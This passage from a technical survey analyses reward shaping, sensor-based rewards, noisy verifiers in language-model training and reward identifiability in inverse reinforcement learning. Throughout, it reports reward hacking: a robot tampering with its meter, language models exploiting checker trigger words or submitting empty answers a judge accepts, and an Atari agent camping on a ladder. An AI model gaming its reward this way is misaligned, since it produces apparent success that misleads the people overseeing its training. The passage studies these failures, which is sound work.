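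*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions under which shaping is safe. For tasks that end, the shaping theorem's standard condition is that the potential must be 0 in every terminal state. Grześ (2017) showed that violating this condition can change what an agent learns to do. The late meter violates it because the potential is −1 if the work ends while a reward from the meter is still outstanding. The designer could fix this by giving the robot the outstanding reward at the end.

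A delay is also harmful if it depends on what the robot does. Suppose the robot has two cleaning methods. One works 80% of the time but leaves the meter damp, so the meter reads one step late. The other works 50% of the time, and the meter reads without delay. Calculated from the meter's rewards, the better method has a value of 7.90 and the worse one 8.18, so the robot learns to use the worse one.

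### A meter that errs at random

Suppose instead that the meter gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, whatever the robot does. A clean room then earns 0.9 per step on average and a dirty room earns 0.1, so the expected sensor reward is 0.1 + 0.8 × the outcome reward.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use the general form of this equation in a survey of 58 studies of a similar problem. Developers often train language models with automatic checkers, which mark each answer right or wrong and give a reward of 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the checker plays the role of the meter. If its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, then

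expected reward = false-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) × true reward.

It takes three steps to show that the noisy meter is harmless in the room:

- Only the average reward matters. As Skalse and colleagues point out, expected returns depend on a random reward only through its mean. This would fail for an agent that also cared how much its return varied.
- The constant 0.1 is a shaping term. If the potential is −1 in every state, then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. This adds 1 to every return.
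- The factor of 0.8 multiplies every return by a positive constant, which preserves the ranking.

A policy with outcome return G therefore has an expected return of 1 + 0.8G on the noisy meter. In E2, this gives 8.02 for cleaning and 1 for waiting. If the meter is wrong half the time, the factor multiplying G is zero and every policy has the same expected return. If it is wrong more often, the factor is negative and the ranking of policies reverses.

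*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) finds the same threshold in a mathematical model of how language models learn from checkers. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, noise slows learning but does not change the final result. If they add up to more than 1, training makes the model worse. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python code and added artificial errors to the checker's verdicts, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

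Other experiments also find some tolerance for random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the score seems not to have depended on the verdicts. The best score was still 0.781 when both rates were 50% and the verdicts carried no information.

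The calculation shows which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments of Rad and colleagues, models scored 14.6 or 16.0 when the error rates added up to 0.7, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. In another study they review, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

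Rescaling can also matter by itself. For a soft-optimal robot, the noisy meter shrinks the reward but not the entropy bonus. With λ = 1, the robot cleans a dirty room in E1 on about 61% of steps, compared with 67% under the outcome reward. Something similar may happen in language models. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and Gupta and Joshi find that random errors lower final accuracy under such a penalty.

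Two changes would make the noisy meter harmful even to a robot that finds the best policy. One is again to let the task end. Suppose the robot has a single job, which gives an outcome reward of 1 and ends the session. If it does the job at once, it earns an average of 0.9 from the noisy meter. If it never does the job, it earns 0.1 per step forever, which adds up to 1 after discounting, so the best policy is never to finish. The constant 0.1 is no longer a shaping term, because its potential is −1 and a shaping term's potential must be 0 when the session ends.

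The other change lets the robot influence the errors. Suppose it can spray the meter with water, after which the meter reads clean 95% of the time even though the room is dirty. Spraying is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.65, which is more than the 8.02 for cleaning. The robot would prefer to clean if the sprayed meter read clean less than about 88% of the time.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", where they could compute the right answer and control exactly how the checker failed. Random errors mostly delayed learning. They also tried checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct solutions and then stopped improving, since nearly every answer already earned full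 reward. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker.

The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues found that a model could collapse even if the checker rarely accepted wrong answers at first. Collapse depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. Gupta and Joshi note that the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, much as the robot in E3 would have no use for a cover that stayed on only half the time.

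### A meter that is right only where training goes

The original meter in the room is always right in *dirty* and *clean* and always wrong in *covered*. The robot can't reach *covered* in E1 and E2, so the meter's error there is a mask of unreachable transitions. The result of Skalse and colleagues implies that this error doesn't change any return. The late and noisy meters, however, rescale the returns.

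A designer who chose between meters by their error rate in E2 would prefer this one, which makes no errors there, to the noisy one, which is wrong 10% of the time. But suppose only this meter has a cover that can come loose. Once the cover comes loose, the robot with this meter covers the meter, while the robot with the noisy one keeps cleaning.

Any change that lets the robot reach *covered*, as in E3, therefore makes this meter harmful. Everitt and colleagues call what the robot then does "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. The robot interferes with the information that the reward function receives about the room, but doesn't change the function itself.

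A state that the robot can't reach also looks the same in the data as one that it hasn't tried yet. If a robot in E3 has never covered its meter, its recordings contain no covered meters, just like recordings from E2. But here the meter can become harmful without any change in the world, once the robot discovers the cover. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged another model's answers to maths problems. In five of ten training runs, the model being trained collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which the judge accepted. All ten runs used the same judge and differed only in their random seeds.

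In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers can't tell from the training record alone whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. They assume the checker accepts every correct answer. The record includes every question, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters. None of this depends on which accepted answers are correct, so the record looks the same whether or not the checker makes mistakes.

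In their setting, though, the mistakes can be among the answers the model gave, so the developers can look for them by independently checking some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues show how to use such audits to reduce the errors. Auditing E1 this way would not help, because even an auditor who compared every reading with the actual state of the room would find the meter right every time.

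## Does shaping itself stay harmless when the environment changes?

Potential shaping, unlike replacing the outcome reward with the sensor reward, leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics. The shaping theorem requires that the bonus depend on the state the robot actually reaches, and that the robot discount future rewards at the rate the designer used to build the bonus. Rewards learned from behaviour often violate at least one of these conditions.

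### Shaping stored as a fixed number

Many methods learn a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the state and action. Such a reward can include shaping only as an average over next states, and that average depends on the dynamics of the environment the data came from.

If we shape the outcome reward in E1 with a potential of −10 in *clean* and 0 elsewhere, the step from *dirty* to *clean* gives 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and every later step in *clean* gives 1 − 9 + 10 = 2. Half of all cleaning attempts in E1 succeed, so a learner that stores one average reward per state and action records −4.5 for cleaning a dirty room, 0 for waiting there and 2 for any action in *clean*.

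This stored reward works perfectly in E1. A clean room is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so V = −4.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × V), which gives 8.18, as before. Now suppose the dirt gets stickier and only 10% of attempts succeed.

| Reward | Value of cleaning, 50% succeed | Value of cleaning, 10% succeed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 8.18 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Shaped reward over (s, a, s′) | 8.18 | 4.74 | 0 |
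| The same shaping, stored per state and action | 8.18 | −14.2 | 0 |

With the stored reward, the robot stops cleaning. The shaped reward over (s, a, s′) subtracts 9 only when an attempt succeeds, so it now subtracts an average of 0.9 per attempt, but the stored reward still subtracts 4.5. In general, the error for each action is γ times the expected potential of the next state under the old dynamics minus that under the new dynamics. Here that is 0.9 × (−5 − (−1)) = −3.6 per attempt.

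This robot still behaves correctly in E2 and E3 because it keeps cleaning as long as more than 25% of attempts succeed, although it overestimates the value of cleaning there (12.07 instead of 8.78). But behaviour in E1 doesn't limit how large the potential can be. If the potential in *clean* were −500, a fall in the success rate from 50% to 49% would make waiting look better.

A potential of +10 in *clean* instead produces the scrubbing reward of 4.5 per attempt. With this reward the robot never prefers waiting, but cleaning has a higher value when it succeeds less often, because the robot keeps trying for longer. The value is 23.7 when 10% of attempts succeed and 5.5 when 80% do, so a designer who used this reward to compare two soaps would choose the less effective one.

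*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the same failure in deterministic environments. Each action in a given state leads to one next state, so a reward r(s, a) can include the exact shaping term for that transition. If the environment changes and the action leads to a different state, the included term is no longer shaping. Skalse and colleagues note that deterministic environments are the extreme case, because a reward over states and actions can then include the shaping term for any potential.

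### Shaping built for a different discount

Making the reward depend on the next state doesn't help if the discount changes. The shaping above subtracts 9 from the robot's reward when the room becomes clean and adds 1 on every later step. At γ = 0.9, the later additions are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 at the moment of the penalty, so they cancel it exactly. At γ = 0.5, they are worth only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1.

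Suppose a designer learns this reward from a person with a discount of 0.9 and gives it to a robot in E1 with a discount of 0.5. Under the shaped reward, a clean room is worth 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. Cleaning is therefore worth V = −4.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × V), or −4.67, so the robot waits, although the true value of cleaning at this discount is +0.67.

With a potential of −10, the robot makes the wrong choice at any discount below about 0.82, and with a potential of −100, it does so even at 0.89. Shaping built for γ = 0.5 would have been harmless at that discount, so the problem comes from the mismatch between the discount the shaping was built for and the one the robot uses, not from the low discount itself.

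### No guarantee for any change

In these examples, an unlucky potential combined with a particular change to reverse the robot's choice. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. It applies when the data leave successor redistribution open, as optimal and soft-optimal behaviour both do. For any old and new dynamics, and any target number for each state and action, there is then a reward that fits the old data perfectly and whose expected rewards under the new dynamics equal the target numbers for every state and action whose effects have changed.

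The proof needs only two equations per action. In E1, cleaning a dirty room has an expected outcome reward of 0. Let x be the reward for a successful attempt and y the reward for a failed one, and suppose someone wants cleaning to give −9 on average in E2. Then

0.5x + 0.5y = 0 (to fit the data from E1)

0.8x + 0.2y = −9 (to hit the target in E2)

The solution is x = −15 and y = 15. Any other target would also have a solution, because two different probability distributions over next states always give two independent equations. With this reward, cleaning in E2 is worth −2.20, so the robot waits, even though cleaning has become more reliable.

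Skalse and Abate turn this into a general result about transfer. If the data can't distinguish rewards that differ by successor redistribution, and the dynamics change for even one state and action, then a reward learned from the data isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in the new environment. The same is true if the discount changes and the data can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping. The only exception is a trivial environment, where all actions in a state have the same effect and the agent never has to choose between less now and more later.

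They also measure how wrong the reward can be, using a distance between rewards called STARC. It runs from 0 to 1 and is small exactly when optimising one reward instead of the other would lose little. After any such change, however slight, and whatever the data, the rewards that fit the data include some that are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. A reward learned under nearly the right dynamics can therefore be far from right.

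In the room example, a reward that is harmless in E1 can become harmful after even a small change in the environment. A reward of −230 for success and +230 for failure averages 0 in E1, where the success rate is 50%, but it makes cleaning slightly worse than waiting if the rate rises to 51% in the new environment. A smaller change would require larger rewards to have this effect, but the data are consistent with rewards of any size.

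An observer can run into the same problem without moving the reward to a new environment. Suppose she thinks cleaning works half of the time, while the person she watches knows it works 51% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error in the assumed dynamics, the error in the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. They prove the same for errors in the assumed discount factor γ. Many behavioural scientists think people discount hyperbolically, in which case any single γ the observer assumes is wrong.

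These worst-case results show that some rewards that fit the data are terrible, but not that a learning algorithm would choose one. Few people would propose a reward of 230 for failing to clean a room, but the data don't rule it out. Any confidence that the algorithm will avoid such a reward has to come from assumptions about the reward or from knowing which rewards the algorithm tends to choose.

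Skalse and colleagues point out that the strongest version also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Without that dependence, the new expected rewards can no longer be arbitrary. But the 3 free numbers that remain in the room are the stored shaping, and they were enough to reverse the choice at a success rate of 49%. So a designer can keep shaping harmless by letting the reward depend on the next state, or rule out successor redistribution by forbidding that dependence, but can't do both.

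### A reward that depends only on the state

Fu and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by learning a reward that depends on the current state alone. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two components against each other. A classifier looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's own policy π:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

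The classifier adjusts the function f to tell the learner's steps from the demonstrator's. The learner then adjusts π to make its steps look more like the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the classifier's best output is D = 0.5 everywhere. Then exp(f) = π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

If f can be any function of state and action, it makes a poor reward for a new environment. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in E1 with λ = 1, f is the short-sighted reward. In each state, the exponentials of this reward add up to 1 across actions, so every state has a value of zero wherever the actions lead. A soft-optimal robot with this reward will therefore copy the old behaviour under any dynamics. In E3, it would cover the meter on about 17% of steps in a dirty room, as often as the demonstrator harmlessly tried to in E1. A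 soft-optimal robot with the outcome reward would do so on about 0.02% of steps, because covering the meter in E3 leaves the room dirty forever.

To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h has the form of potential shaping, so it can absorb the shaping while g learns the reward. The designer then keeps g and discards h. The paper shows that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g ends up as the true reward plus a constant, and h as the optimal value function plus a constant.

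They call a learned reward "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. Their main theorem is that a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics under three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward depends only on the state and reproduces the demonstrator's policy.
- The training environment links all of its states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

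The proof relies on the fact that shaping is restricted when rewards depend only on the state. If two such rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, they differ only by an averaged shaping term with some potential f. This term must be the same for every action, because neither reward depends on the action. If one action leads to *clean* and another to *covered*, then f must be equal in those two states. If such comparisons connect every state, f is constant, and the rewards differ only by a constant.

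E1 fails the linking condition because only *covered* leads to *covered*. Restricting the learner to state-only rewards therefore removes the stored shaping, but it does not help the learner choose between the outcome reward and the sensor reward, because both depend only on the state.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong for rewards over (s, a, s′), since the outcome reward plus potential shaping depends on the next state and still has the right optimal policies under all dynamics. The converse does hold for rewards over states and actions. Under dynamics where all actions have the same effect, a true reward that depends only on the state makes all actions equally good, so the learned reward must be the same for every action in a given state.

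### How well the method transfers

In their transfer experiments, Fu and colleagues trained a demonstrator on a known reward, hid that reward from the learner, and then changed the environment. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and they moved the wall to block the old route. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run forwards, and they shrank and disabled two of its legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

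| What the researchers transferred | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| A policy copied from the demonstrator | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Learned reward over states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Learned reward over states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. With the same reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its two working legs, but it scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward. With the reward over states and actions, the point kept trying to take the blocked route, much like the robot with the short-sighted reward.

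The restriction can also make a learner worse at imitation. When the task was to copy a simulated running cheetah in an unchanged environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the version with actions scored 1,840.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) later showed a gap in the theory with a three-state environment that meets the linking condition but doesn't determine the reward. Two of the states can never be left, and the third is followed by any of the three with equal probability. The original proof assumes that f must be equal in any two states that can follow the same state. But if the person's actions don't affect which of them comes next, only the average of f matters.

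This counterexample has the same layout as E3, but in E3 the person can influence which state comes next by waiting, cleaning or covering. Each of these actions must give the same expected f, which forces f to be constant. Zhang and Zhou propose a replacement condition, which requires the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, minus the identity matrix, to have rank one less than the number of states. E3 fails this condition even though soft-optimal behaviour there determines a state-only reward up to a constant. Their matrix averages over the person's actions, so it loses the information in the person's choices.

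Zhang and Zhou also found that good imitation doesn't imply good transfer. They replaced the method's policy optimiser with soft actor-critic, a more efficient algorithm that adds an entropy bonus. The learner copied the demonstrator faster and better, but its reward transferred poorly to changed mazes and altered ants. When they learned the reward with an optimiser without this bonus and used soft actor-critic only in the new environment, the results were close to those from training on the true reward. They attribute the poor transfer to the entropy bonus, which they say leaves a trace of the old policy in the learned reward. This explanation is less certain than the result, because their proof assumes a demonstrator that doesn't optimise for entropy, but they trained the demonstrators in their experiments with soft actor-critic.

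Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, report that the original method also performs worse in practice when the environment is random, where its theory doesn't apply. They learn a model of the dynamics and use it to compute the expected potential of the next state, making the shaping term γ × (expected Φ(s′)) − Φ(s). They prove that this leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics. Because the term depends on the dynamics, the guarantee requires the designer to recompute it whenever they change. In the room, the term for cleaning is −4.5 in E1 and becomes −0.9 when only 10% of attempts succeed.

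### Rewarding a state for its value

Shaping can also go wrong when people apply only half of it. The value function is a natural potential because it measures how promising each state is. Shaping with this potential adds the value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one. People who design or teach rewards often leave out the subtraction and reward an agent just for being in a promising state.

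Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can produce the worst possible policy. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. The table sets their variables M, the large reward, to 100 and ε, the small probability, to 1%.

| State | True reward | Effect of "move" | Effect of "stay" |
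|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 1% chance of reaching the instrumental goal | none |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | leads to the terminal goal | none |
| Terminal goal | 100 | leads to the common state | leads to the common state |

The best policy is always to move. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

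Suppose a designer rewards the instrumental goal with 5 instead of −1 because it leads to something good. Under her reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns only 105 / 102 ≈ 1.03. An agent that maximises her reward will therefore follow the worst policy.

Proper shaping would not have this effect. The instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, and the terminal goal's is about 99 higher. With these values as the potential, the agent gains 97 when it reaches the instrumental goal and 2 when it moves to the terminal goal, then loses 99 when it returns to the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal adds nothing, because the potential doesn't change.

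Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β as the weight on the value function in a mixture (1 − β) × reward + β × value, ignoring shifts and changes of scale. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the worst policy becomes optimal if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers in the table, a β of about 2% is enough.

A learner can make this mistake even if nobody designs it to. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour and judge each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. A common learning method assumes that they count only the rewards in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this method learns the value function itself, plus a constant, if the clips show single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons connect all states. In their example with ε = 1%, maximising this learned function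 gives the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

This particular failure doesn't occur in the room. In E1, a dirty room has a value of 8.18 and a clean one has a value of 10, so a robot that received these values as rewards would still clean, because it can stay in the most valuable state forever. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can return often to states with high value and low reward.

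Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from a real system comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key, and the learned reward rose as it climbed. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. This fits the explanation, but Marklund and colleagues did not test it experimentally, and their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real rewards.

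Restoring the subtracted term removes the problem in theory. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that using the optimal advantage (the value of an action minus the value of the state) as a reward preserves the optimal policies. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated this advantage.

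## Can watching behaviour in several environments settle which reward it is?

A person who gets a reward of 1 for each step in a clean room and a person who gets 4.5 for each attempt at scrubbing behave identically in E1. If both are soft-optimal with λ = 1, each cleans a dirty room on about 67% of steps. In E2, where 80% of attempts succeed, the first person cleans on about 70% of steps and the second on about 59%. The second person cleans less often in E2 because success ends the scrubbing and is more likely there than in E1.

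The scrubbing reward fits the behaviour in E1 because it equals the outcome reward plus a shaping term averaged over E1's dynamics. The same shaping averaged over E2's dynamics would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 per attempt. One person's reward per attempt can't be both 4.5 and 7.2, so an observer who sees the same person in both rooms can rule out this explanation.

### A shaping term has to hide twice

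For a single environment, Cao and colleagues showed that the rewards r(s, a) that fit soft-optimal behaviour differ by one free number per state. If w₁(s) are these numbers, the reward can change by w₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected w₁(s′)) with no effect on behaviour. A second environment has its own dynamics, perhaps its own discount, and its own free numbers w₂(s). A change in the reward stays hidden in both environments only if

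w₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected w₁(s′) in the first) = w₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected w₂(s′) in the second)

for every state and action.

Constants always solve this equation. If w₁ is the same number everywhere, the change adds the same amount to every reward, which can't be detected from behaviour. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if w₁ or w₂ is constant in every solution. They prove that if two soft-optimal people share a reward and act in two such environments, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

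The proof applies the single-environment formula to each person, writing the same reward in terms of the first person's policy and value function, then in terms of the second person's. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation per state and action, in which only the value functions are unknown. Any two solutions differ by a solution of the equation above, so the value functions are known up to constants. The formula then gives the reward.

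Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under all dynamics. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that shaping leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged too. A second environment can still expose shaping in a reward r(s, a), because such a reward can include shaping only as an average over next states, which is right for only one set of dynamics.

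If the observer allows rewards over (s, a, s′), it can't detect true shaping in any environment with the same discount, but the shaping does no harm there. A second environment then helps by limiting successor redistribution, which shifts reward between possible next states without changing the average. E1 and E2 give two different averages of the rewards for a successful and a failed cleaning attempt, and together these determine both rewards up to shaping.

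### The rank test in the room

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to finding the rank of a matrix. The matrix represents the equations, with one row for each state and action and one column for each unknown, or 2|S| columns for |S| states. Its rank is the number of independent constraints on the unknowns, which can't exceed 2|S| − 1 because constants always remain free. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum, and that this is equivalent to the condition of Cao and colleagues.

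The room has three states and three actions, so the matrix has 9 rows and 6 columns. The reward is settled if the matrix has rank 5. Let d, c and v be the free numbers for *dirty*, *clean* and *covered*. The table shows the change in reward that could not be detected from behaviour in each environment.

| State and action | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action in *clean* | 0.1c | 0.1c | 0.1c |
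| Any action in *covered* | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Waiting in *dirty* | 0.1d | 0.1d | 0.1d |
| Cleaning in *dirty* | 0.55d − 0.45c | 0.82d − 0.72c | 0.82d − 0.72c |
| Covering in *dirty* | 0.1d | 0.1d | d − 0.9v |

Each environment starts with its own d, c and v, but the first three rows force these to be equal across any pair of environments, so only the last two rows can add anything.

For E1 and E2, the cleaning row gives 0.55d − 0.45c = 0.82d − 0.72c, so c = d. The covering row adds no further constraint. This leaves two numbers free, d and v, so the rank is 6 − 2 = 4. The observer learns how the rewards in *clean* and *dirty* compare, which eliminates the scrubber, but the reward in *covered* can still be anything. Setting v = 10 and the other numbers to 0 adds 1 to the reward in *covered* only, which turns the outcome reward into the sensor reward.

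The calculation even assumes that the observer sees what the person does in a room where the meter is already covered. These observations don't help. Nothing the person does there has any effect, so someone who loves a covered meter and someone who hates it both take all three actions equally often.

For E1 and E3, the cleaning row again gives c = d, and the covering row gives 0.1d = d − 0.9v, so v = d. The rank is 5, and behaviour in the two environments determines the reward up to a constant. When the room is dirty in E3, a soft-optimal person covers the meter on about 48% of steps under the sensor reward and about 0.02% under the outcome reward.

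E3 alone is enough to tell these two people apart, but E1 also rules out other candidates. For example, a person with the sensor reward who loses 9 whenever they try to cover the meter behaves in E3 exactly like someone with the outcome reward. In E1, trying to cover the meter achieves nothing, so this person waits about 8,100 times as often as they try it, while someone with the outcome reward does both equally often.

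| Environments observed | Rank | What remains undetermined, besides a constant | Outcome and sensor rewards separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 4 | The reward in *covered* | No |
| E2 and E3 | 4 | How much of the reward is for scrubbing and how much for a clean room | Yes |
| E1 and E3 | 5 | Nothing | Yes |

The rank therefore shows how much ambiguity remains, but not whether what remains is dangerous. Comparing behaviour in E2 and E3 separates the outcome reward from the sensor reward. But cleaning works equally well in both environments, so the comparison can't rule out the possibility that the person gets a reward of 7.2 for each attempt at scrubbing and nothing for a clean room.

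### Why more variety may not help

Rolland and colleagues' test for three environments requires a rank of 3|S| − 1, which is 8 for the room. If the third environment is another room where the cover doesn't work, the rank is 7, however often cleaning succeeds there. Even a hundred such rooms would leave the rank one below the requirement, because v never appears outside the *covered* row.

Watching people with different discounts can also help, even in a single environment, because a patient person gives more weight to what an action leads to. Rolland and colleagues show that two discounts are enough exactly when the actions differ sufficiently in their effects. The test is to subtract the transition probabilities of each other action from those of the first, stack the differences in a matrix, and check whether its rank is |S| − 1, which is 2 in the room. E3's matrix has rank 2, but E1's has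 rank 1, so watching both patient and impatient people in E1 would reveal nothing about *covered*.

Failures like this are rare when the dynamics are random. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair differed enough to give the maximum rank, 35. Training environments are not random, however. If a designer locks the meter away in every room, varying the floors, the dirt and the soap will remove the shaping but won't separate the outcome reward from the sensor reward. That requires at least one room where the person can make the meter's reading differ from the outcome.

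The reward can be hard to learn even when the environments pass the test. Suppose the cover in E3 stays on only 1% of the time. Together with E1, this room still gives a rank of 5. But a person with the outcome reward covers the meter about 7% less often than they wait, and a person with the sensor reward about 2% more often, so telling them apart takes thousands of steps in a dirty room. Cao and colleagues point out that the relevant quantity is the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the matrix. A singular value near zero means that some change in the reward has almost no visible effect on behaviour.

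The second-smallest singular value also matters when the observer has only an estimate of the dynamics, since a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues show that, with k actions and an error of at most ε in each estimated transition matrix, the true environments pass the rank test if the estimated singular value is above ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. The person being observed also has to know the dynamics, because someone in E3 who believes that the cover is jammed will act as in E2.

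### Faults that nobody controls

Real meters sometimes fail on their own, and we might be able to learn from these failures without giving anyone access to the meter. Suppose a working meter in E2 has a 1% chance of jamming on each step, after which it reads clean forever. The person can see the jam but can't cause or repair it.

These jams do distinguish the outcome reward from the sensor reward. After a jam, a person with the outcome reward still cleans a dirty room on about 70% of steps. A person with the sensor reward gets 1 per step whatever they do, so they take all three actions equally often.

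But suppose a third person gets the outcome reward plus a bonus of 5 for every step in which the meter is jammed. This person also cleans on about 70% of steps, before and after the jam. The bonus is large, but they can't affect when the meter jams, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action. If they could jam the meter themselves, they would do so as soon as the room was clean, or sooner.

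Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, and not on the person's actions or the rest of the state. If the states include such a variable, observing any number of people in any number of environments cannot determine the reward up to a constant, even if the variable changes at different rates in different environments. The proof adds a constant to the reward wherever the variable has one particular value, such as "jammed", without changing anyone's behaviour. E1 and E2 are an extreme case, because whether the meter is covered never changes there. The result no longer applies once the observer sees an environment where the person can influence the fault.

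The lost information can be substantial. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. With 400 states, the matrix needed a rank of 799 to identify the reward, but its rank was 552. In a grid where wind pushes the agents around, observing more agents, each under a different wind, revealed more of the reward up to the fourth agent and nothing more after that.

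Assumptions about the form of the reward can resolve ambiguity that behaviour alone leaves. In the firm model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: output, remaining capital and investment. The weights were then fully determined. A designer could similarly assume that a person cares only about whether the room is clean and whether the meter reads clean, in unknown proportions. She can't work out both weights by watching the person in E1 and E2 alone, because the second feature minus the first is 1 in *covered* and 0 elsewhere, and behaviour in those environments doesn't reveal that change to the reward. If random jams are added, she can work out both weights. A person with an added bonus for jams, equal in clean and dirty rooms, would still behave the same way, but the assumption excludes this person because no mixture of the two features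 produces such a bonus.

### Choosing the environments

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, the observer should choose the more revealing ones. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who can choose the environments, like a psychologist who rearranges a maze for a mouse. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the subject acts optimally, without the randomness of a soft-optimal person.

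They distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward. "Representational" unidentifiability covers differences that no experiment can reveal, such as adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all of them by a positive number. It also includes the constant reward, which fits any behaviour. "Experimental" unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains because the experimenter hasn't yet tried an environment that would resolve it.

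Amin and Singh remove the first kind of ambiguity by rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when they match after rescaling. The outcome reward is 0, 1 and 0 in *dirty*, *clean* and *covered*, and the sensor reward is 0, 1 and 1. Both are already on this scale and they don't match, so the ambiguity between them is experimental.

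An experimenter who could impose any dynamics would need very few experiments. She first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, pairing up states and letting the subject stay in one or move to the other. In each remaining state, she then lets the subject choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. She repeats the offer with different odds to find where the subject switches. She can run these comparisons for all states at once, so for d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε).

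In the room, a single gamble distinguishes the two rewards. Starting from *covered*, the subject can leave the meter covered forever or take an even chance between *clean* forever and *dirty* forever. The subject takes the gamble if it has the outcome reward and refuses if it has the sensor reward.

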